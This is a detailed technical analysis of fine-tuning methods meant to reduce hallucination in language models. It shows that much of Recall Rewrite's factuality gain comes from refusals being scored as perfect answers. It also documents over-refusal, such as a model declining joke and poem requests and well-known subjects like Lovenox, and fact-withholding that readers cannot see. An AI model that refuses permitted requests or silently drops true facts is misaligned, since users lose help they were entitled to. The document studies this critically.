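UNIT-cut's gain is the easiest to interpret. On biographies, the share of claims that were supported rose by nine points, while refusals and coverage hardly changed. The percentages imply about 6,100 unsupported claims instead of 9,000 and almost the same number of supported ones, so the gain can't be explained by refusing or by leaving out correct detail. Evidence Rewrite removed more unsupported claims from the biographies, about 4,000, but also lost 1,400 supported ones.

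Recall Rewrite has the highest scores, and its FActScore on biographies is more than double that of standard SFT. But the model refused to describe 252 of the 500 people, and each refusal counts as a perfect answer.

The official Qwen 3 assistant, which went through much more training, refused to write about almost as many people (243). It still made 6,100 supported claims about the rest, which was 60.5% of its claims, so a model that refuses often can still give full answers when it answers. More demonstrations alone don't seem to achieve this. When Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on Tülu 3, a much larger public collection of demonstrations, only 34.4% of its claims in biographies were supported.

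### Separating refusals from better answers

The simplest correction is to leave refusals out. If a model refuses r of the 500 prompts and has a FActScore of S, its average on the prompts it answered is

(500 × S − 100 × r) ÷ (500 − r)

For Recall Rewrite on biographies, this gives (38,200 − 25,200) ÷ 248, or about 52%. The same calculation gives about 34% for standard SFT, so the gain shrinks from 42 points to 19.

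Even this comparison favours Recall Rewrite, because the standard model's average still includes nearly all the people Recall Rewrite declined to describe. Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case of the problem in KnowRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model more for declining a question than for answering it wrongly. On 500 short questions, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7% after KnowRL training, but the share of questions refused rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

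A fairer test uses only the prompts that both models answered. The fact-checker in this experiment labels each claim true, false or not known, and the scores ignore the "not known" claims. The table gives the average number of true and false claims per answer.

| Test | Prompts both answered | Standard SFT: true / false | Share true | Recall Rewrite: true / false | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
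| Biographies | 248 | 14.7 / 15.6 | 49% | 10.3 / 8.0 | 56% |
| WildHalu | 444 | 17.1 / 4.5 | 79% | 13.8 / 2.6 | 84% |

On the same people, the share of true claims rose by seven or eight percentage points. Recall Rewrite made fewer false claims than standard SFT for 215 of the 248 people and more for 22. On WildHalu, it made fewer on 265 prompts and more on 78.

These averages also allow a rough estimate of what refusing alone would have achieved. Suppose the standard model had declined the same 252 people and left its other 248 biographies unchanged. Its score would have been

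(252 × 100 + 248 × 48.5) ÷ 500 = 74.5

The next table applies this to both tests. It uses the share of true claims across all answers instead of the average of the answers' scores, so the first and last rows differ slightly from the published FActScores.

| | Biographies | WildHalu |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 36.5 | 76.7 |
| Standard SFT with Recall Rewrite's refusals added | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Recall Rewrite | 78.3 | 85.9 |

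On biographies, refusals account for about 38 of the 42 points gained, and better answers for the other four. On WildHalu, refusals and better answers each account for about half of a nine-point gain. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the higher FActScore reflects a more cautious model, not better answers at equal coverage. Their significance tests use scores that count refusals as perfect, so they can't show whether the answers improved.

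Shorter answers may explain part of what remains. On the 248 shared biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30 to 18. Min and colleagues found that later claims in a biography were less accurate for every model they examined, probably because nationality and profession come first and early mistakes lead to later ones. Stopping sooner would therefore raise the share of true claims even if the model had learned nothing about the limits of its knowledge. Nobody has compared the two models on biographies of equal length.

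It is also unclear whether Recall Rewrite's answers are better than UNIT-cut's. Recall Rewrite's 56% covers people on whom even the standard model did fairly well, while UNIT-cut's 45% covers nearly everyone. If UNIT-cut kept its nine-point lead over standard SFT on the 248 shared people, the two methods would score about the same, but the published results don't include that comparison.

### Whom the model refuses to describe

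Counting refusals as perfect answers exaggerates their value, but many were useful. Recall Rewrite declined to describe 252 people, and the standard model wrote biographies of all but four of them. In 224 of those biographies, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. Only the one on the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was mostly right, with 39 true claims and 13 false ones.

Maja Jager is a Danish archer. The standard model described her as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show and represented Sweden at Eurovision, and 21 of its 22 claims were false. Recall Rewrite gave the better answer, replying that it had insufficient information.

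The totals imply that refusing removed about 5,100 false claims and 1,400 true ones, all about people that only the standard model described. For people that both models described, Recall Rewrite's shorter answers removed about 1,900 false claims and 1,100 true ones. Refusing was therefore more selective than shortening, because it removed about 3.6 false claims for each true one, compared with about 1.7.

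Refusals were much less selective on WildHalu, where the subjects are generally better known. Judging from the totals, they removed roughly as many true claims as false ones. Of the 55 subjects Recall Rewrite declined, the standard model was mostly wrong about 31 but at least 70% right about eight. One of the eight was Lovenox, a brand of the blood thinner enoxaparin. Recall Rewrite gave the same refusal as it had for Maja Jager, while the standard model explained what the drug treats, how patients take it and its side effects, and all 21 of its claims were true.

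When the model does answer, it can still make things up. Asked about Glaceon, a Pokémon character, Recall Rewrite wrongly described it as having wings and a small triangular tail, and 15 of its 22 claims were false. But it sometimes gets facts right that the standard model gets wrong. It correctly described Monocle3 as software for analysing gene activity in single cells, whereas the standard model called it an implant for treating Parkinson's disease. Both models started from the same weights, and removing claims from training answers can't teach a model what Monocle3 is, so the base model probably already held the information and training on the edited answers made it easier to recall.

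The standard model's answers are only an approximate way to judge refusals, since Recall Rewrite might have answered differently. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes a more direct test for short questions. The test lets a model refuse, then uses a second prompt to force an answer to each refused question. If the forced answers are mostly wrong, the refusals were justified. Nobody has applied this test to the recall-filtered model.

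### Refusing unanswerable questions

UnknownBench measures refusal separately from writing. Its three parts contain questions with false premises, questions about invented concepts, and ordinary questions in which an invented word replaces a real noun. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses, and precision is the share of its refusals that fall on unanswerable questions. Because Becker and colleagues used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in each part, recall and precision together determine how often the model refuses questions it should answer, which the fifth column shows.

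| Questions | Model | Recall | Precision | Answerable questions refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | Standard SFT | 56.6% | 83.1% | 12% | 72.6% |
| | Recall Rewrite | 64.1% | 74.0% | 23% | 70.8% |
| Invented concepts | Standard SFT | 43.9% | 79.0% | 12% | 66.1% |
| | Recall Rewrite | 66.3% | 71.4% | 27% | 69.9% |
| Invented words | Standard SFT | 50.7% | 67.7% | 24% | 63.3% |
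| | Recall Rewrite | 79.1% | 62.6% | 47% | 65.9% |

Recall Rewrite made the model refuse much more often, but only slightly improved its choice of which questions to refuse. The model refused more of the unanswerable questions in every part, but also about twice as many answerable ones. Accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake equally, rose by 3.8 and 2.6 points in two parts and fell by 1.8 in the third.

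The paper reports a larger improvement because it relies on F1, calculated here from precision and recall. Recall Rewrite has the best F1 in all three parts, between 68.7% and 69.9%. However, F1 is a poor guide here because a model that refused every question would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7%, which would beat standard SFT in two of the three parts.

UNIT-cut wrote more accurate biographies but refused fewer questions about invented concepts than standard SFT did (37.7%). A model can therefore learn to make fewer false claims about real people without learning to recognise invented concepts.

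### Varying only the share of known claims

The five training sets differ in many ways besides how much of their content the base model knows. The experiment that varied the share of known claims comes closest to isolating that cause. These are its results on WildHalu, with the average number of claims per answer worked out from the totals:

| Known claims in training | Refusals | Coverage | Claims per answer | Share supported | FActScore |
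|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 5,418 | 15.9 | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| 50% | 45 | 5,806 | 16.2 | 78.7% | 80.4% |
| 0% | 22 | 4,458 | 11.8 | 79.0% | 79.5% |

Excluding refusals, the scores are about 83%, 78% and 79%, so a gain of about four points remains, compared with about ten on biographies. Brevity can't explain this result, even though Becker and colleagues didn't equalize the length of the training answers. The model trained only on known claims wrote answers about as long as the half-known model's and much longer than those of the model trained on unknown claims. No published comparison is limited to prompts that all three models answered, so some of the gain may still come from declining harder subjects.

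As on biographies, the model trained on the set with half of the claims known had almost the same accuracy as the model trained on the set with none known, but it made about 1,300 more supported claims.

The effect on refusals is more striking. Each training set contained the same 302 refusals, yet on biographies the fully known model refused 214 prompts and the other two only 13 and 4. Adding refusals to a training set is therefore not enough to make a model refuse. This is probably because a model can learn to refuse when it lacks knowledge only if the ordinary answers in its training set don't also state unfamiliar facts with confidence. This explanation has some support from UnknownBench, where the models trained on more unknown claims refused about as few invented concepts and words as conventionally trained models did, and more of their refusals were mistaken.

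A second model shows a similar effect on accuracy. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, an earlier version of the UNIT-cut study, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on growing portions of a collection of human answers rich in specialised facts. Training on the whole collection instead of a tenth of it lowered the share of true claims from 56.5% to 50.2% on biographies and from 82.2% to 73.8% on WildHalu. After they removed the claims the model was least sure of, training on more of the collection made the model more accurate, so more training in itself can't be the cause of the decline.

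### Fewer refusal examples and stricter tests

Becker and colleagues also varied how strictly Recall Rewrite tests a claim. Under the usual rule, the answers to two of the five questions must entail the claim, and two may contradict it. For this experiment, they cut the refusal examples to 100 in every training set so that a stricter rule couldn't add more. The last row shows the main Recall Rewrite model for comparison.

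| Rule for keeping a claim | Claims kept | Biographies: refusals | Coverage | Share supported | WildHalu: coverage | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on contradictions | 84.7% | 38 | 3,870 | 43.2% | 6,877 | 80.5% |
| One entailing question is enough | 83.2% | 34 | 3,854 | 43.0% | 6,603 | 80.9% |
| Usual rule | 79.4% | 66 | 2,989 | 43.9% | 6,006 | 82.8% |
| No contradictions allowed | 62.3% | 40 | 2,802 | 49.3% | 5,312 | 84.3% |
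| Three questions with both answers entailing | 53.6% | 65 | 3,198 | 49.8% | 5,206 | 82.3% |
| Usual rule, 302 refusal examples | 79.4% | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 6,157 | 84.2% |

(Claims kept are a percentage of those that require knowledge.)

With the usual rule, cutting the refusal examples from 302 to 100 reduced refusals on biographies from 252 to 66 and lowered the FActScore from 76.4% to 49.7%. The known claims were the same in both cases. Together with the previous experiment, this suggests that a model refuses often only if it is trained on enough refusal examples and on ordinary answers that stay within its knowledge.

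With fewer refusals, Recall Rewrite also compares less favourably with UNIT-cut. When it was trained with 100 refusal examples, 43.9% of its claims on biographies were supported, against 45.1% for UNIT-cut, which made about 2,000 more supported claims. Recall Rewrite was still slightly more accurate on WildHalu (82.8% against 81.2%), but made a quarter fewer supported claims. Much of its advantage on obscure people therefore depends on the refusal examples. Adding similar examples to UNIT-cut's training set would show whether the resource-intensive recall test is necessary, but nobody has tried it.

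Stricter rules generally gave more accurate answers with fewer supported claims. Compared with the usual rule, however, the strictest rule did slightly worse on WildHalu and lost 800 supported claims, but improved both accuracy and coverage on biographies. Ignoring contradictions kept more claims and lowered accuracy on both tests, which suggests that contradictions help identify unknown claims. The number of refusals on biographies had no clear relation to strictness. Each row comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

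### How far the figures can be trusted

All of Becker and colleagues' comparisons in this section use a four-billion-parameter base model and a few thousand English demonstrations. Their results for the 7B OLMo model show effects in the same direction, but a much larger model would have more of the knowledge in the human answers and might refuse less. In both writing tests, the model describes one named person or thing, so the tests don't show whether it becomes more accurate at other tasks, such as comparing two policies or explaining how to repair a bicycle.

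The fact-checking is automatic and imperfect. It follows the procedure of Wu and colleagues, who prompt the checking model to use both the retrieved passages and its own "latest knowledge", so a claim can pass even if the passages don't support it. The checker also accepts vague statements too easily. It marked 15 of the standard model's claims about Glaceon as true and only four as false, although the description was largely invented.

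Amatya and colleagues found further problems with VeriScore, a related procedure that also rejects many true claims. When they ran it twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. It also gave credit for true statements unrelated to the question. Removing these statements lowered the share of claims supported on biographies by 4 to 7 points for models that wrote full answers.

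Becker and colleagues checked every model in the same way, so the differences between models are more reliable than the percentages, provided the checker makes similar mistakes on all of them. Recall Rewrite sometimes replaces a precise fact with a vague one, as when the pound of vegetation a groundhog eats each day became "a modest amount". If the trained model learned to do the same, its claims would pass the check more easily, and some of the measured gain in accuracy would come from a loss of precision.

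## What is lost in detail, helpfulness and effort

Factuality scores don't measure how useful an answer is to a reader. A biography with only one sentence scores 100% if that sentence is true. Wu and colleagues therefore measured usefulness separately when they tested UNIT-cut, which deletes the quarter of claims for which the base model's uncertainty is highest.

### More truthful but less informative answers

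They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on LFRQA, which has 14,016 questions with short human answers in seven fields, including biomedicine, finance and technology. These answers are full of niche facts, and by UNIT-cut's own measure, the median claim in them is less familiar to the model than the median claim in LIMA. They trained on 10%, 40%, 70% and all of LFRQA, both as written and after UNIT-cut, then repeated the runs with LIMA's 1,022 demonstrations added. LIMA covers more general requests, and its answers are more than five times as long as LFRQA's.

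Truthfulness is the share of claims that pass a fact-check. For informativeness, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model fine-tuned on LIMA alone. It judged relevance, depth and detail under the instruction "Do not take correctness into consideration". It compared each pair in both orders, and opposite verdicts counted as a tie. The informativeness score is the share of wins plus half the share of ties, so 50 means parity with the LIMA-only model. Each cell gives the score before and after UNIT-cut.

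| Training data | Truthfulness: biographies | Truthfulness: WildHalu | Informativeness: biographies | Informativeness: WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of LFRQA | 56.5 → 59.7 | 82.2 → 87.1 | 22.1 → 16.0 | 25.9 → 16.9 |
| 40% | 53.4 → 65.5 | 79.0 → 87.7 | 15.6 → 9.5 | 18.8 → 10.3 |
| 70% | 49.2 → 70.0 | 75.3 → 86.5 | 16.8 → 10.6 | 19.7 → 11.2 |
| 100% | 50.2 → 70.5 | 73.8 → 88.9 | 15.6 → 10.0 | 18.8 → 10.5 |
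| 10% of LFRQA, plus LIMA | 51.0 → 61.3 | 79.4 → 81.4 | 34.7 → 23.0 | 33.8 → 24.9 |
| 40%, plus LIMA | 47.5 → 63.5 | 73.9 → 85.2 | 29.9 → 15.8 | 31.7 → 16.3 |
| 70%, plus LIMA | 44.3 → 61.1 | 73.7 → 87.0 | 30.1 → 12.6 | 26.4 → 13.5 |
| 100%, plus LIMA | 46.8 → 64.3 | 73.0 → 86.1 | 26.3 → 12.8 | 27.4 → 12.9 |

Every truthfulness score rose and every informativeness score fell. Adding LIMA to the unedited data instead raised informativeness by 7 to 14 points and lowered truthfulness by 1 to 6.

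With all of LFRQA in the training set, LIMA added 10.7 points of informativeness on biographies before UNIT-cut was applied and only 2.8 after. This drop is odd, because only 171 of LIMA's demonstrations are purely fact-seeking, the kind UNIT-cut is meant to edit. The model may learn its style for factual answers mainly from factual demonstrations, in which case hundreds of detailed answers to other requests would make little difference.

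The choice of data can still limit how much detail is lost. The model trained on the filtered mixture with 10% of LFRQA wrote more truthful biographies than the model trained on the unfiltered 10% alone (61.3 against 56.5), and its biographies were about as informative (23.0 against 22.1). On WildHalu, the two models scored within a point of each other on both measures.

Wu and colleagues tested the changes with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether they tend to be positive or negative. They report p-values of 0.0017 for the fall in informativeness and 2.33 × 10⁻¹¹ for the rise in truthfulness. The second is probably a misprint, since with 32 comparisons the test can't give a value below 2.33 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both values overstate the certainty because the test assumes the comparisons are independent, but the training sets overlap.

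The tests also pool Llama-3.1-8B with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen's truthfulness rose in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 5 points compared with Llama's 12, but its informativeness also rose in 11 of them. Only Llama's results are therefore evidence of a loss of informativeness. That evidence is solid because Llama's informativeness on WildHalu fell by 8 to 15 points, while the paper's two sets of WildHalu informativeness scores for the same unedited models differ by only 1 to 4 points.

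GPT-4o also rewrote the rest of any answer that lost a claim, with instructions to sound helpful and fluent and to use plenty of logical conjunctions. LFRQA answers average nearly nine claims, so GPT-4o must have rewritten a large share of them. The rewriting could explain why Qwen's answers became more informative, and it may hide part of Llama's loss. A control in which GPT-4o rewrote every answer without deleting anything would have separated the effect of rewriting from the effect of deletion.

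### What a judge that ignores truth can measure

A judge that ignores correctness gives an invented detail the same credit as a real one. It would probably rate the standard model's biography of Maja Jager, which wrongly describes the archer as a Eurovision singer, above a short and accurate one.

This could make the loss look much larger than it is. In the tests by Becker and colleagues, UNIT-cut removed many unsupported claims from the biographies but almost no supported ones. If GPT-4o had judged the new biographies as it did for Wu and colleagues, it might well have called them less informative. The same may have happened with Llama, but the study doesn't count true and false claims, so it is unclear how much of the missing detail was true.

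There are also reasons to take the loss seriously. The unfiltered LFRQA models already lost most comparisons with the LIMA model, so their score had little room to fall, and the drop from 15.6 to 10.0 is more than a third of it. People who can't check an obscure fact are in much the same position as the judge and may prefer the fuller answer, so a developer who relies on user ratings could conclude that filtering made the model worse even if it removed only errors.

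Losses of completeness or helpfulness also appeared in some tests of HALT, FLAME and NOVA's familiarity ranking.

### Why useful details are often the least certain

A detail is informative if the reader doesn't already know it. Somebody who asks about a botanist probably knows that she studied plants and wants her dates, her books and where she worked. Few documents mention those facts, so a model has had few chances to learn them. Facts that appear in many documents are easy for the model to learn, but the reader usually knows them already.

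Wu and colleagues illustrate this, perhaps unintentionally, with a request for information about Paris. The ordinary model's answer describes Paris as the capital of France, lists the Eiffel Tower and the Palace of Versailles as landmarks, and gives the population as over three million. The filtered model's answer contains only the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Filtering removed two errors, since Versailles is outside the city and the population is closer to two million, but it also removed the Eiffel Tower and left only a fact that almost anyone asking would already know.

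A model may assign high confidence to the century of a botanist's birth but not to the year. Giving only the century can then be better than deleting the claim. How much precision to give up depends on the reader. Someone who plans to check everything may want uncertain leads, but someone who will act on the answer may not.

*Factuality on Demand* (2026) leaves this choice to the user, who specifies the required level of factuality in the request. Each training example pairs a question and a required level with an answer stripped of just enough low-confidence content to meet that level. At the same factuality, the fine-tuned model gave more informative answers than its base model given the same instruction. Even at the strictest setting, though, just 23.6% of its answers contained only verified facts, compared with none from the untrained baseline.

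Reinforcement learning can reward detail directly, which a filter can't. Chen and colleagues used a logarithmic detail term, under which going from 5 supported claims to 10 adds more than three times as much reward as going from 25 to 30. This encourages the model to add claims to a sparse answer more than to one that is already detailed.

### Code, mathematics and following instructions

Becker and colleagues also tested whether editing the training answers damages skills that have little to do with obscure facts. They ran their Qwen 3 4B models on four benchmarks:

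- HumanEval+ contains programming problems, and the score allows ten attempts at each.
- GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.
- IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as putting a title in double angle brackets.
- TruthfulQA appears here in its multiple-choice form.

| Training answers | HumanEval+ | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
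| Human (standard SFT) | 83.8 | 83.6 | 57.5 | 54.4 | 69.8 |
| FLAME | 87.8 | 81.3 | 54.3 | 54.2 | 69.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 83.0 | 81.6 | 56.6 | 52.6 | 68.5 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 85.6 | 82.6 | 52.3 | 52.2 | 68.2 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.3 | 81.3 | 54.3 | 55.5 | 68.9 |

Recall Rewrite averaged only 0.9 points below standard SFT. It did slightly better on code and TruthfulQA, but worse on mathematics and instruction-following.

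On GSM8K, only the Recall Rewrite model failed on 102 problems, and only the standard model failed on 71. The mistakes were ordinary slips, such as giving the $3 tip as the answer when asked for the total cost of a $15 pizza delivery with a tip of one fifth. The model never refused a problem, and Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to variation between training runs. They may be right, but chance in the choice of problems would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty, and the models trained on the four edited sets all scored below the one trained on human answers. Training each model several times would settle whether the standard model's single run was lucky or editing the answers slightly reduces mathematical skill.

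The loss on IFEval is easier to explain because it comes mostly from refusals. The Recall Rewrite model began its response with a refusal on 30 of the 541 prompts. It satisfied the instructions on 4 of those 30, while the standard model satisfied them on 20. That 16-prompt gap accounts for almost all of the 3.2-point difference between the models. On the 504 prompts where Recall Rewrite's response contained no refusal phrase, the two models scored almost the same, 56.3% and 56.5%.

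Most of the refused prompts were requests for jokes, poems, riddles or raps. When asked for a short joke about a man who works at the US tax office, the model replied that it had insufficient information. It probably learned to refuse such requests from mistakes in its training data, where the teacher had replaced the answers to prompts such as "Tell me a funny joke!" with refusals. This should be easy to fix, since a joke rarely depends on facts the model lacks.

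Not every refusal that IFEval penalises is a mistake, though. Another prompt asked for a 200-word essay on the 2000 US presidential election. The standard model passed because it put the title in the required brackets, but its essay wrongly described George W. Bush as the incumbent president.

Recall Rewrite's responses were also less detailed, which IFEval doesn't measure. They averaged 209 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 273 for the standard model. Refusals explain only part of the difference, since the other responses were still nearly a fifth shorter. None of the four benchmarks measures whether a person would prefer the longer version, and Becker and colleagues didn't run a test like AlpacaEval. Their results support the claim that filtering preserves basic skills, but don't show whether it preserves helpfulness.

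The number of demonstrations affects instruction following more than any of these edits does. The same base model scored 71.7% on IFEval after standard SFT on the much larger Tülu 3 collection, 14 points higher than after standard SFT on Open Assistant.

### Withholding true facts

Recall Rewrite removed about 2.4 claims per demonstration from the Open Assistant answers for Qwen 3 4B. Becker and colleagues didn't count how many of these were true, but volunteers wrote the answers, and most of the claims deleted in the published examples are true. The model therefore learns to say less than the volunteers knew.

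The main argument for accepting this is that developers have better ways to supply facts. With retrieval, the model reads relevant documents before it answers, and the developer can update those documents without retraining. Continued pre-training can show the model a new fact many times in different contexts. SFT then only has to teach the model how to answer. The formal condition for knowledge-aligned fine-tuning allows for retrieval because it exempts any claim that the prompt supplies. If a passage in the prompt gives the botanist's birth year, the training answer can state it.

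Becker and colleagues didn't test their models with retrieval, and a model trained to refuse when it can't recall an answer might also refuse when the retrieved text contains it. Continued pre-training changes the model's knowledge, so developers would have to do it before filtering. Otherwise the filter would remove facts that the model was about to learn.

SFT can teach facts with little forgetting, which is one argument against withholding unfamiliar claims. Kaplan and colleagues showed this by penalising a model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. Their model learned answers to short questions, which is very different from using a fact well in an essay. Still, companies often fine-tune a model to teach it their specialised field, and for them the unfamiliar claims may be the most valuable part of the data.

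A second objection applies mostly to large models, which have usually stored the facts they fail to recall. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, failed recall accounts for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and leading models failed on only 11% to 12% of the facts when they could reason before answering. Filtering demonstrations by immediate recall might teach such a model not to try to recall facts that it could retrieve by reasoning.

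Recall Rewrite also withholds facts without telling the reader. Its instructions cast the teacher as a "redaction editor" who removes "restricted information" and must not add anything new. A reader of the edited dark matter answer cannot tell that a percentage is missing. "I'm not sure what share of matter this is" would also meet the formal condition, since it states no unknown fact, and the reader would know what to look up. The secretive wording of the instructions may also encourage the teacher to cut too much, as it did with ChatGPT's list of abilities.

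The case for withholding is therefore strongest for a small model with a search tool, because most failed claims really are missing from the model's knowledge and the product can look them up. It is much weaker for a large model that reasons before answering, or for a specialist model with no other source of facts.

### The cost of building the data

Becker and colleagues paid $43.98 to process 3,468 demonstrations with GPT-5-mini at OpenAI's discounted batch prices. The next table scales the cost of each step up to a million demonstrations of the same kind.

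| Step | Cost for 3,468 | Cost for a million | Depends on the base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the claims | $1.98 | $570 | No |
| Write the questions | $27.64 | $7,970 | No |
| Judge the base model's answers | $10.92 | $3,150 | Yes |
| Rewrite the gold answers | $3.44 | $990 | Yes |
| Total | $43.98 | $12,680 | |

The total leaves out the compute used to sample from the base model. Each demonstration contains 11 or 12 claims that require knowledge, and each claim takes ten sampled answers, so a demonstration needs about 115 answers. A million demonstrations would need about 115 million. Each answer is a single sentence, so the sampling is manageable for a model with four billion parameters, but larger models need more compute. Longer training answers would also increase the compute, since it depends mainly on the number of claims.

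Becker and colleagues consider the procedure too expensive for large training sets and call for cheaper ways to test knowledge. That is fair for an academic group, but $13,000 is little compared with the cost of developing a leading model. UNIT-cut is cheaper because it needs no questions, so Recall Rewrite would need a clear advantage to justify its extra steps.

The edited answers are specific to one base model, because knowledge differs between models. A developer who changes the base model, or trains the old one further, has to test the claims again. The claims and questions, which account for two thirds of the cost, don't depend on the model. Reusing them would reduce the cost for a second model to about $4,100 per million demonstrations, plus the sampling. Becker and colleagues have published the claims, questions, answers and judgements for both of their models, so other researchers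 could already reuse the claims and questions from the Open Assistant data. They could also check how much the two models' lists of unknown claims overlap. If similar models lack mostly the same facts, one edited training set might work for several of them.

Dependence on a strong teacher is harder to reduce. GPT-5-mini does everything except answer the questions, so its tendencies affect the data at every step. Becker and colleagues suggest using several teachers, openly available ones, or human checks on a sample. They also expect good questions to be harder to write when an answer combines many facts with reasoning. They haven't tried the procedure on longer dialogues, other languages or tool-use tasks. A company training its most capable model may have no stronger teacher and would then have to use one of its earlier models, which could share some of the new model's factual errors.
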